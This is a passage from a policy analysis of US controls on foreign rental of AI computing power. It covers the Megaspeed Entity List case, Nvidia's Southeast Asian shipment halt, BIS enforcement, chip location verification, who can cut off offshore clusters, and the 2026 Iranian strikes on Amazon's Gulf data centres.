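An operator cannot observe a run's purpose either. Weeks of synchronised computing look the same whether the finished model is for a Malaysian bank or a client in Beijing. The operator therefore mostly has to rely on what the customer tells it when applying the provision on non-Chinese customers that train models for Chinese companies. It could demand access to the customer's logs, but customers rent whole machines partly to keep their work private.

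Law firms also describe the restricted customers differently. Morrison Foerster includes only companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds companies that people or entities in those countries own or control. A start-up based in Singapore that has no parent company but is controlled by investors in Shanghai would count only under Jones Day's description.

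Critics are right that the burden falls first on operators that question their customers. An operator that gets a vague answer has to turn the customer away, and a less careful competitor may take the business. The rule is meant to prevent this by making the chip supplier responsible as well, so that a careless operator risks losing its next shipment of chips. That depends on suppliers being able to cut off a suspect customer, and the Megaspeed case gives reason to doubt that they can.

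### Megaspeed

The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published in mid-November, gives the official account of the Megaspeed case. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), Commerce began investigating the Singaporean cloud company in 2024 after noticing signs that chips were being diverted. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation but has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

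Bloomberg's review of trade records found that Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, and Megaspeed reportedly rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Alice Huang took a controlling stake in the company in 2023 and left in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

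Accounts of the case often confuse two suspicions, that the chips were moved into China and that they were rented to Alibaba while they stayed in Southeast Asia. Moving them without a licence would have broken US law at any time since 2023, but renting them had a reasonable legal defence until November 2026. That defence would be weaker if the customer had paid for the chips in advance, and Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals.

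Megaspeed says its business is legal and complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

Whether the investigation stalled is also disputed. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that it paused after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The US Commerce and Justice departments described the handover to Justice as a normal step after the inspection, according to 吳 (2026), *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (roughly, "US Commerce and Justice departments jointly publish progress of Megaspeed investigation in rare move, rebutting inaccurate reports").

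Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, claims that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia listed it. He has also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He gave no public evidence for the purchases. If he is right, Nvidia could not keep its chips from a customer it had identified as a risk.

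BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not assert that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. One of the other six companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a unit of Alibaba, which called its inclusion "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

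McGuire thinks the listing achieves little because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips and the listing omits Footnote 4, which would extend it to foreign-made goods based on American technology. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed without a licence is now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS has the stronger argument, because a separate rule already puts advanced AI chips under US control worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* concludes that the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

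The question of where the chips went does not depend on the allegation that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which remains unproven. CNN reported that US officials disagree about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

### How the Nvidia scandal changed policy

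Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, and BIS announced the Remote Access Rule three days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its contents, since a 132-page rule is unlikely to have been written in a week and BIS had considered controls on the region since at least July 2025.

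Its effect on the Megaspeed listing is clearer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not acted, and the listing followed within two weeks. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day, after President Trump pressed it to do so.

Congress has also become less receptive to Nvidia. In 2025 the company, with White House support, led successful lobbying against a measure in the annual defence bill that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include three chip bills in this year's defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and includes provisions against remote access. None of the three was law on 4 December,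 but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### BIS's capacity to enforce

The Megaspeed case is the best evidence of how quickly BIS can act. BIS suspected the company in 2024, inspected it in June 2025 and listed it in November 2026, by which time Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars of equipment. Staffing explains some of the delay. In 2023 BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. An officer who inspected two sites a week would need about 20 months to visit each of Malaysia's 117 data centres (some still under construction) and Thailand's 60 once. More officers could visit them all sooner, but an inspector would still need the operator's customer records to learn who uses the chips.

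Politics explains what the staff shortage at BIS does not. BIS added no names to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision, and Washington has held off listing DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Even a short-staffed agency could have added a name it had already investigated.

The New York Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to weaken restrictions on AI chips, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The story concerned A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 and expected to supply a Chinese technology company. Its operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick once led and his sons now run. If A201 opens as planned, the operator will probably need a licence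 from Lutnick's department, whose decision will show how strictly it applies the rule.

The two departments cite a better record on smuggling, with 17 defendants charged in six investigations. The charges concern hardware shipments, which have shipping papers and serial numbers. A rental has neither, so a case about one would rest on contracts and messages held abroad.

The monthly reports on shipments to American companies in the five listed countries will help BIS count chips at those sites, but they do not identify the tenants who later log in.

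Insiders may be a cheaper source of evidence. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and the House has yet to vote on, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblower rewards are well suited to detecting remote access because a salesperson or network engineer often knows who a reseller's real customer is. BIS has not said how it will measure whether the new rule works, a gap that Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also raises.

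### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would make exporters secure advanced chips against diversion. Its House sponsors promoted it as a location-verification law, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 did not require tracking technology or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) (roughly, "Chip Security Act passes US House committee; anti-smuggling duties for Nvidia and AMD").

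The text resolves the difference by defining a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include both periodic audits at the buyer's site and technical checks, and letting Commerce choose. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits give smugglers time to move chips and that inspections should be random. She also criticises the deadline of one year after enactment, though the year is a maximum.

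The strictest option uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware, so that another machine cannot answer for it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A chip in Johor can respond to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

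The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, but a later Nvidia announcement gives his account some support. On 30 November the company said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits.

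Location checks would do little about remote access. A Blackwell chip that ByteDance rents in Johor is at its declared location, so it would pass. The checks could still help indirectly, by making it harder for companies that lose rental access to replace it with smuggled chips.

### Where the demand would go

Lawful rental probably kept smuggling down because, as the National Law Review suggests, people had little reason to divert chips into China when they could apparently deliver the computing power legally. Closing the rental route restores the incentive to smuggle, and smugglers are already well organised. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

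However, smugglers would struggle to replace all the rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that at least 1.2 million H100-equivalents are rented, which is about 480,000 Blackwells. If October's grey-market price of $2.8 million was for a standard eight-chip B300 server, buying that many chips at that price would cost about $168 billion, compared with $36 billion at normal prices, and buying on that scale would raise the price further. At normal Blackwell prices, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would have held about 33,000 chips, or 7% of the rented total. Prosecutors see only part of the trade, but undetected smuggling would have to be many times larger than that case to supply the rest.

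Permitted sales of the H200 looked like a better substitute in early 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says Washington sent "mixed signals" by reopening those sales in the same month that Congress was moving to restrict remote access. According to Eastland, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the quarter ending in October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would have bought 80,000 H200s, and matching the rented pool at that quarterly rate would have taken nearly four years. Nvidia has since said that it has stopped selling licensed H200s, though sales could resume because the AI Overwatch Act targets the more advanced Blackwell class.

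Chinese chips are already scarce even though Chinese developers can rent compute abroad, so a developer that lost its cluster in Malaysia would have to wait for them. A richer buyer such as ByteDance might get some chips that would otherwise go to Huawei's other customers, but China's total supply would not increase.

Data centres in the United States may be another substitute. Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so as written it appears to leave a Chinese company free to rent chips that stay in a data centre in Virginia. American cloud companies may be reluctant to offer much, given that Oracle dropped its Tencent lease after officials expressed concern. It is also easier to enforce a prohibition by discouraging a few large companies than by depending on hundreds of operators overseas.

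Most of the lost capacity would therefore probably not be replaced for the first year or two. Supporters of the rule can accept a good deal of evasion because they want Chinese developers to pay more and wait longer. Making developers buy smuggled chips at nearly five times the normal price serves that purpose almost as well as denying them chips.

The stronger objection is that ending rental helps Chinese chipmakers in the longer run. Developers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips have to adapt their software to Huawei's, and each one that does makes the next switch easier and gives Chinese chipmakers a more dependable customer. Rental had let the largest Chinese companies postpone that work. How much the switch speeds up China's chip industry depends on whether software or manufacturing is holding it back, and at present manufacturing looks like the tighter limit.

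## Who can cut off access, and how quickly

Tenants sign leases of three to seven years, but several parties can cut off their access, some of them overnight. A Chinese developer that loses a rented cluster may wait a year or more for replacement capacity.

The US government and Nvidia mostly control future chip deliveries, and a cluster already running in Johor would keep running if deliveries stopped. The operator and the host state control the data center, so either can stop a training run in progress.

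| Who can act, and how | Speed | Legal basis | Precedent | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government: notice to one company | On receipt | EAR provisions on individual notice | Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | Washington relented after three months, but sales did not recover |
| US government: new licence requirement | Four days for new shipments, 90 for running services | Export Control Reform Act | Remote Access Rule, November 2026 | By licence or a new rule |
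| US government: loss of a status | At once, or about four months | Amendment of the EAR | Hong Kong, 2020; South Korean chip factories in China, 2025 | Partial: the factories got annual permits instead |
| Chip vendor: refusal of orders | Days | Its freedom to choose customers, within its contracts | Nvidia's halt to four countries, November 2026 | Whenever the vendor chooses |
| Chip vendor: end of parts and updates | Months to years | Warranty and support contracts | Nvidia's withdrawal from Russia, 2022 | Easy |
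| Operator: suspension of accounts | Minutes | Service contract | Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025 | Easy until the operator rents the chips to someone else |
| Host state: power or permits | Minutes for power, months for permits | Electricity and planning law | Kazakhstan's cryptocurrency mines, 2022 | Easy for power, slow for permits |
| Host state: seizure | Days | Emergency or expropriation law | The chipmaker Nexperia in the Netherlands, 2025; no reported case with an AI cluster | Possible in law, but the damage can outlast the order |
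| Tenant's own government: pressure not to buy | Weeks | Often informal | Beijing and the H20, 2025 | At the government's discretion |

### Washington

BIS can act fastest by sending a single company a letter that takes effect on receipt. It did this with the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing of 15 April 2025 that the government had told it on 9 April to get a licence for H20 sales to China or to any company with a Chinese parent. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

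The reversal came on 14 July, when Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a trade truce in which Washington also lifted controls on chip-design software and China agreed to sell more rare-earth minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had earlier denied any such exchange, now called the H20 curbs "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Washington is more likely to lift a control that it can trade away, but a tenant would have had to follow the mineral talks to predict when.

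Nvidia's H20 sales did not recover after the United States allowed exports to China again. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, nearly all of it before the notice. In the quarter that ended in October, it sold about $50 million. By then Chinese regulators had questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia can resume exports of its H20 AI chip to China*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that Washington need not fear military use of Nvidia chips, because China could not rely on technology that the United States might cut off at any time. That risk could also deter Chinese companies from using the chips in their data centres.

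In December 2025 the US government also approved sales of the more powerful H200 to selected Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the sales were subject to a 25% duty and that the chips had to pass through the United States so officials could inspect each one. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped those sales. A three-year lease signed in early 2025 would still have had more than a year to run after all of these changes.

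Rules take longer to issue than letters, and word of them often gets out first. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* described a draft licence requirement for the two countries in July 2025, sixteen months before BIS adopted a wider one. The draft left open what conditions would apply to using American chips in overseas data centres, so operators in Malaysia had good warning that new chips might need a licence, but much less that BIS would regulate services they were already providing. BIS announced the final rule on 15 November 2026, giving exporters four days before it took effect, plus up to 30 days to complete shipments already on the way.

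A status, meaning a standing entry in the regulations that spares its holder individual licences, is sometimes safer, but it can also be withdrawn. In June 2020 the Commerce Department suspended Hong Kong's preferential treatment with immediate effect, as Beijing imposed a national security law there. In August 2025 it gave about four months' notice that it was withdrawing a standing authorisation that had let Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, bring American tools into their factories in China. Washington later gave them annual permits. Holland & Knight notes that BIS also deleted a similar authorisation for data centres under the Remote Access Rule.

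### Nvidia's halt

On 26 November 2026, a week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carried the story, three people with knowledge of the matter said Dell and Supermicro had told buyers that Nvidia would not release their orders, but the three did not know whether the halt was temporary. Reuters' *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* reports that Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately respond to its questions. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the next day that he could not confirm the reports, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026). By early December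 there was no report that shipments had resumed.

If the reports are right, Nvidia went further than the rule required, since they mention no exception for American companies, which the rule exempts. The reports do not mention Brazil, which is subject to the same licence requirement. Nvidia had reason to be cautious, because an illegal shipment could lead to prosecution, whereas a delay would only annoy a customer. House committees were also about to question Huang.

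Some American developers may lose capacity too. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) points to Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, which is developing two Malaysian sites to support OpenAI and has agreed to rent computing power to Meta. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American end users as well as American consignees, but it is unclear whether it covers a tenant that only logs in to Firmus's machines. Indian Defense News also cites a source who said a mechanism exists to release the delayed shipments, but it gives no date for their release.

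An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that nobody understood the application procedure, although the 90 days had already begun. Part of the confusion is that there are two licences, one for new chips and one for continuing to serve large Chinese customers after 17 February 2027. CNA conflates the two, reporting that operators obtain the 90-day licence by proving they have no restricted customers, but operators without such customers do not need that licence.

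The halt affected planned clusters most. Bankers who had agreed to finance Aolani, which was planning ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, a fifth of the cluster's reported cost, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. The Thaiger reported that Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, expected existing sites to be affected less than new ones. It also cited an Institute for Progress forecast that Southeast Asia would hold about 75% of China's overseas AI computing by the end of 2026. A long halt would keep the region's capacity at its present size.

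Nvidia finds it harder to cut off one customer than four countries. A ban on one company does little if its subsidiaries can still place orders. Accounts differ on whether Nvidia's do-not-sell list stopped Megaspeed's purchases. Huang told House members in December 2026 that he had learned at some point that Megaspeed was on the list, according to Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*. He could not recall why Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed or whether it had subsidiaries, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary in Ozimek's *Key takeaways from Huang’s congressional testimony* (2026).

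Nvidia's other ways of cutting off access are slow. Without replacement parts, a cluster would shrink only as its chips failed. Assuming 5% failed for good each year, about 90% would still be working after two years. Installed drivers would also keep working, although the operator would miss security fixes and support for new kinds of model. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, after Chinese regulators had raised the possibility. It will now require foreign cloud companies to install software that can report where processors are, but that ability alone would not let Nvidia turn them off.

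### The operator

The operator can cut off access just by closing the tenant's accounts. Cloud contracts commonly allow this for non-payment, for prohibited use, or when a change in the law makes the service illegal.

An operator may act on the law of any place where it does business, so an Indian customer of an American company can lose service because of a European decision. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and messaging accounts. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid in full and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the accounts on 30 July. These were office services, but an operator could cut off a training cluster by the same mechanism. The case also shows the value of a local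 court that can hear the customer quickly.

Oracle cancelled its lease with Tencent after officials expressed concern, although no rule then in force clearly required it to. Operators will often give way like this if they can replace the tenant, because they care more about getting their next shipment of chips than about keeping any one customer. They can usually find a replacement while chips are scarce, although some operators in Southeast Asia have struggled to find customers who are neither Chinese nor American.

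A tenant has the least leverage when it has paid in advance, because an operator that evicts it already has the money while the dispute goes to arbitration.

### The host state, and the tenant's own

A host government can cut off electricity faster than it can win a court case. When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, many miners moved their machines to Kazakhstan, where the grid operator disconnected them during a power shortage in January 2022. Giving households priority was reason enough to do this, even if the government had nothing against the miners. An AI cluster is a similar load because it uses a lot of power and few local voters depend on it.

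Withholding permits works more slowly and mainly affects new sites. In Thailand, for example, officials held up approvals in 2026 while they wrote new criteria. A host country can also use its authority on Washington's behalf, as Malaysia did when it ordered its operators not to serve Megaspeed. Washington had been asking for such help since at least March 2025. That month, Malaysia's trade minister said the Americans wanted proof that servers reached their intended data centres and did "not suddenly move to another ship", as quoted in Gao and Hawkins, *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*.

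There are no reports of a government seizing an AI cluster. The nearest case in the chip industry is Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch manufacturer of simple chips. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law meant for shortages of essential goods to give itself the power to block the company's decisions. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that production lines would shut down. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but supplies remained disrupted. The host government could take control of the company in a day, but that did not secure the rest of its supply chain.

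Discussions of offshore compute leave out the tenant's home government more often than any other party. Beijing undid much of the H20 reversal by discouraging purchases. Tom's Hardware reported that when Washington approved the H200, Chinese officials considered import limits that would have required buyers to order Chinese chips as well. Beijing could put similar pressure on companies that rent abroad, although the shortage at home gives it reason not to. American tenants face President Trump's threat to tax companies that build data centres overseas.

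### Two theories of who gains the upper hand

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign investors can lose bargaining power after they invest, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company builds a copper mine, it can go elsewhere, so the host country offers low taxes and other generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, and the host can raise taxes, renegotiate or nationalise. The pattern is strongest when the asset is immobile, the technology is stable, the host can learn to run the site and the output can be sold to anyone. Stephen Kobrin (1987) later tested the idea on manufacturing in developing countries and found little sign of it, because companies that kept bringing in new technology kept their bargaining power.

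The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global systems for payments, data and supplies tend to concentrate in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or deny others its use (the chokepoint effect). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, which disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

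Advanced chips fit the second theory closely. Nearly all the chips developers want come from one American vendor, and US law still applies to them abroad. The Remote Access Rule's customer checks and monthly reports let Washington see who uses them, and licensing lets it refuse access. Farrell and Newman also expect hubs to lose their power if states use them too often, because others build ways round them. Huang made a version of this argument in his prepared testimony, saying that restricting American suppliers could help Huawei. The H20 reversal shows a more immediate limit, since China has its own chokepoint in rare earths and traded some access to them for chips.

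Vernon's account also fits what happened in Southeast Asia, except that the United States gained rather than the host. Operators spent billions on data halls that are worth little without accelerators, and BIS then changed the terms for obtaining those chips. A hall may last twenty years or more and its chips perhaps five, so the operator needs new US permission several times over the building's life.

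### What a seized cluster would be worth

A host that seizes a copper mine has copper for decades. Chips lose their relative value much faster. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the computing performance of the leading AI clusters grew about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and early 2025. If that pace continues, a cluster that is the world's largest on the day of the seizure will have, t years later, this share of the leading size:

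share = 1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ

That is 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. A host that wants to stay near the frontier therefore needs new deliveries almost at once, which Washington and Nvidia would be unlikely to approve. By this test, the bargain doesn't become obsolete, at least for a host with frontier ambitions and an American tenant.

If the leading clusters grew only 1.5 times a year, the seized cluster would still be 44% as large as the leading ones after two years. A slowdown in AI investment would therefore make a host less dependent on its suppliers, just when tenants had sunk most of their money into completed sites.

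The share also measures only relative size. A seized cluster does as many calculations in its third year as in its first. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three months, whether in 2027 or 2028. That would be enough for a government that wanted its own capable model and did not mind being two years behind. The cluster would also remain useful for inference, although older chips cost more to run.

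A host country is more likely to demand more money than to seize a cluster. Thailand's proposed tariff for data centres is 1.05 to 2.05 baht per kilowatt-hour above the general rate. A cluster of 60 megawatts before cooling, the size of the one ByteDance planned in Malaysia, would pay roughly $17 million to $32 million more a year under that tariff. The cluster itself would cost about $2.5 billion. No tenant would leave over an extra charge of about 1% of that a year, and a host could add several such charges before anyone did. Vernon's theory still holds in this milder form, because a tariff gives Washington little reason to stop deliveries.

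The calculation also assumes that Washington would object, as it would if Abu Dhabi took over OpenAI's cluster. If Malaysia evicted ByteDance, BIS would more likely treat it as cooperation and view the next licence application more favourably. A host's need for new chips therefore protects American tenants but gives the host a reason to evict Chinese ones. China can retaliate through trade and investment, as it did over Nexperia, so a host would not evict a Chinese tenant lightly.

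A cutoff would not stop a host from using model weights it had already copied. Sixteen B200 chips, with about 190 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a trillion-weight model, so the host could run a copied model for officials or a security service without new deliveries. The copy would become outdated as newer models appeared, but the developer could not retrieve or disable it. The developer and chip supplier could still threaten to withhold newer models and more chips, but this deters copying only if the host expects to be caught.

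Huang made a similar argument about chips in May 2025, saying that customers "very well monitor themselves" because they want to keep buying Nvidia's technology (quoted in CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). That is plausible for a government or a national telecoms company, which expects to need later generations of chips, but not for an intermediary that can make a fortune on a single order and then close. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang accepted in his December interview that some chips had reached China.

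### Terms that make access last

No contract can bind BIS, but the parties can arrange things so that cutting off access costs more or hurts less.

**Notice.** A tenant needs enough notice to finish a run and copy the results home. BIS gave existing services 90 days, about the length of a large training run, so a developer whose cluster was running on 19 November 2026 could have started a run that day and finished it before the deadline. An operator can promise similar notice of its own decisions to cut off access, and agree to keep prepaid rent in escrow (held by a neutral third party) until the tenant has used the service. But the operator will normally insist on an exception for changes in the law, which the tenant fears most.

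**Spare capacity elsewhere.** A developer that copies its checkpoints home every day loses little finished work if it is cut off. If it has done 60 days of a 90-day run, it can complete the rest on a cluster a third of the size in another 90 days. Keeping such a cluster idle is expensive, since 12,000 Blackwells at $3 per chip-hour cost about $315 million a year. It is cheaper to take capacity that normally serves users in another country and switch it to training in an emergency, though the service would suffer somewhat. Large cloud companies already move customers' work between sites this way, including after military attacks. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that a state or a smaller company running its own data centre has nowhere obvious to move its work.

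**Mixed ownership.** If a local partner owns the building and an American company owns the chips, a host government that seizes the site harms its own investor and still lacks replacement parts. American control also reassures the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in June 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if approved American operators ran both the data centre and the cloud, according to Bangkok Post. A host that accepts this gets a more reliable supply of chips, but the US government can then press the operator to shut off machines already running, which is harder when it controls only deliveries. Mixed ownership does little for Chinese tenants, because BIS looks at the ultimate parent of whoever uses the computing power.

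The Emirati companies' place on BIS's list has an April 2027 deadline and Washington can revoke Saudi Arabia's licence, so neither is permanent. A place on the list is still harder to withdraw in practice than a licence. BIS has to publish a change to the regulations, which everyone on the list will see, and eight large American companies now have a reason to object. The South Korean chipmakers' experience suggests that the practical gain is a few months' notice and a chance to negotiate a replacement for what they lost.

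**Mutual investment.** In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied contracts that courts cannot easily enforce, compared mutual investments to an exchange of hostages, because each side gives the other something it would hate to lose. Gulf funds own shares in American AI developers, and G42's Core42 is expanding in the United States, so American courts and sanctions can reach these assets. Core42 raised $550 million from the bank HSBC in June 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. That is much less than the roughly $2.4 billion that the 35,000 chips Washington first approved for G42 would cost at the price per chip of ByteDance's planned cluster. Borrowed money is also weak security, because the bank shares the loss. The Emirati funds' stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are probably better security, because a seizure in Abu Dhabi would damage companies that the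 funds partly own.

Few of these terms are open to Chinese developers. The US government will not grant them a status, and large American investments in Chinese AI companies are politically infeasible in both countries. Chinese developers can keep each tenancy below 12 million TPP, which is too little for a frontier run, or sign shorter leases and pay less in advance. Shorter leases shift the risk to the operator, which will charge for it and find it harder to borrow money for the chips.

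## Whether hostile neighbours make Gulf compute unreliable

Abu Dhabi's stakes in American AI companies give it a reason not to seize an American cluster, but they don't deter Iran from attacking one. In March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Critics of building in the Gulf see the strikes as proof that the region is unfit for frontier training clusters, while supporters see them as a risk to be managed.

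### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells cloud computing from "regions". Each region contains several availability zones, which are groups of data centres. The zones are far enough apart that a fire in one leaves the others running. The UAE region has three zones.

AWS first announced that "objects" had hit the zone called mec1-az2 at about 4.30 pm on 1 March and started a fire, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). By the next morning a power fault had affected a second zone. AWS then said that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that another had come down close to one in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage.

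AWS urged its customers to move their work to other regions. Most customers in Bahrain had done so by April, when an attack or its effects disrupted a second zone there and the whole region went offline, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS said it could not restore data held only in the UAE zone mec1-az2 or only in the Bahrain region. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes AWS's two updates. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. It promised news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no reopening date for either.

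Customers in Bahrain who kept copies in two zones had followed the usual advice. That advice protects against accidents, which seldom happen in two places at once, but not against an enemy that attacks several sites. AWS's two Gulf regions also failed together, so a company in Dubai that kept its backup in Bahrain could not use it.

### Why Iran attacked them

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site to determine the role of such data centres in supporting American military and intelligence work, according to Mail.ru's *В КСИР заявили об ударе по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне* (roughly, "Revolutionary Guards announce strike on Amazon data centre in Bahrain"). EnterpriseAM quotes a stronger claim, that the site had "played a key role" in giving intelligence to the US military. Neither report includes evidence for the claim.

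The insurance broker Howden considers Iran's strikes the first known deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centres, according to Világgazdaság's *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat* (2026). In the same article, Ed Galvin, founder of the research company DC Byte, says he thinks it no coincidence that Iran hit Amazon, which has held part of a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government since 2021. But large American technology companies run few Gulf data centres entirely by themselves, and Amazon runs most of those, so it was the obvious target for anyone looking for American ones.

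President Trump suspended the ceasefire with Iran on 8 July. Later that month Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles, this time in reply to American strikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* notes that nobody had independently verified the claim. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline since April.

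If Iran attacks data centres because the American military uses them, an operator can lower the risk by refusing military work. If it attacks them in retaliation for American strikes, American ownership is enough to make a data centre a target, and a cluster that only trains models is as exposed as any other.

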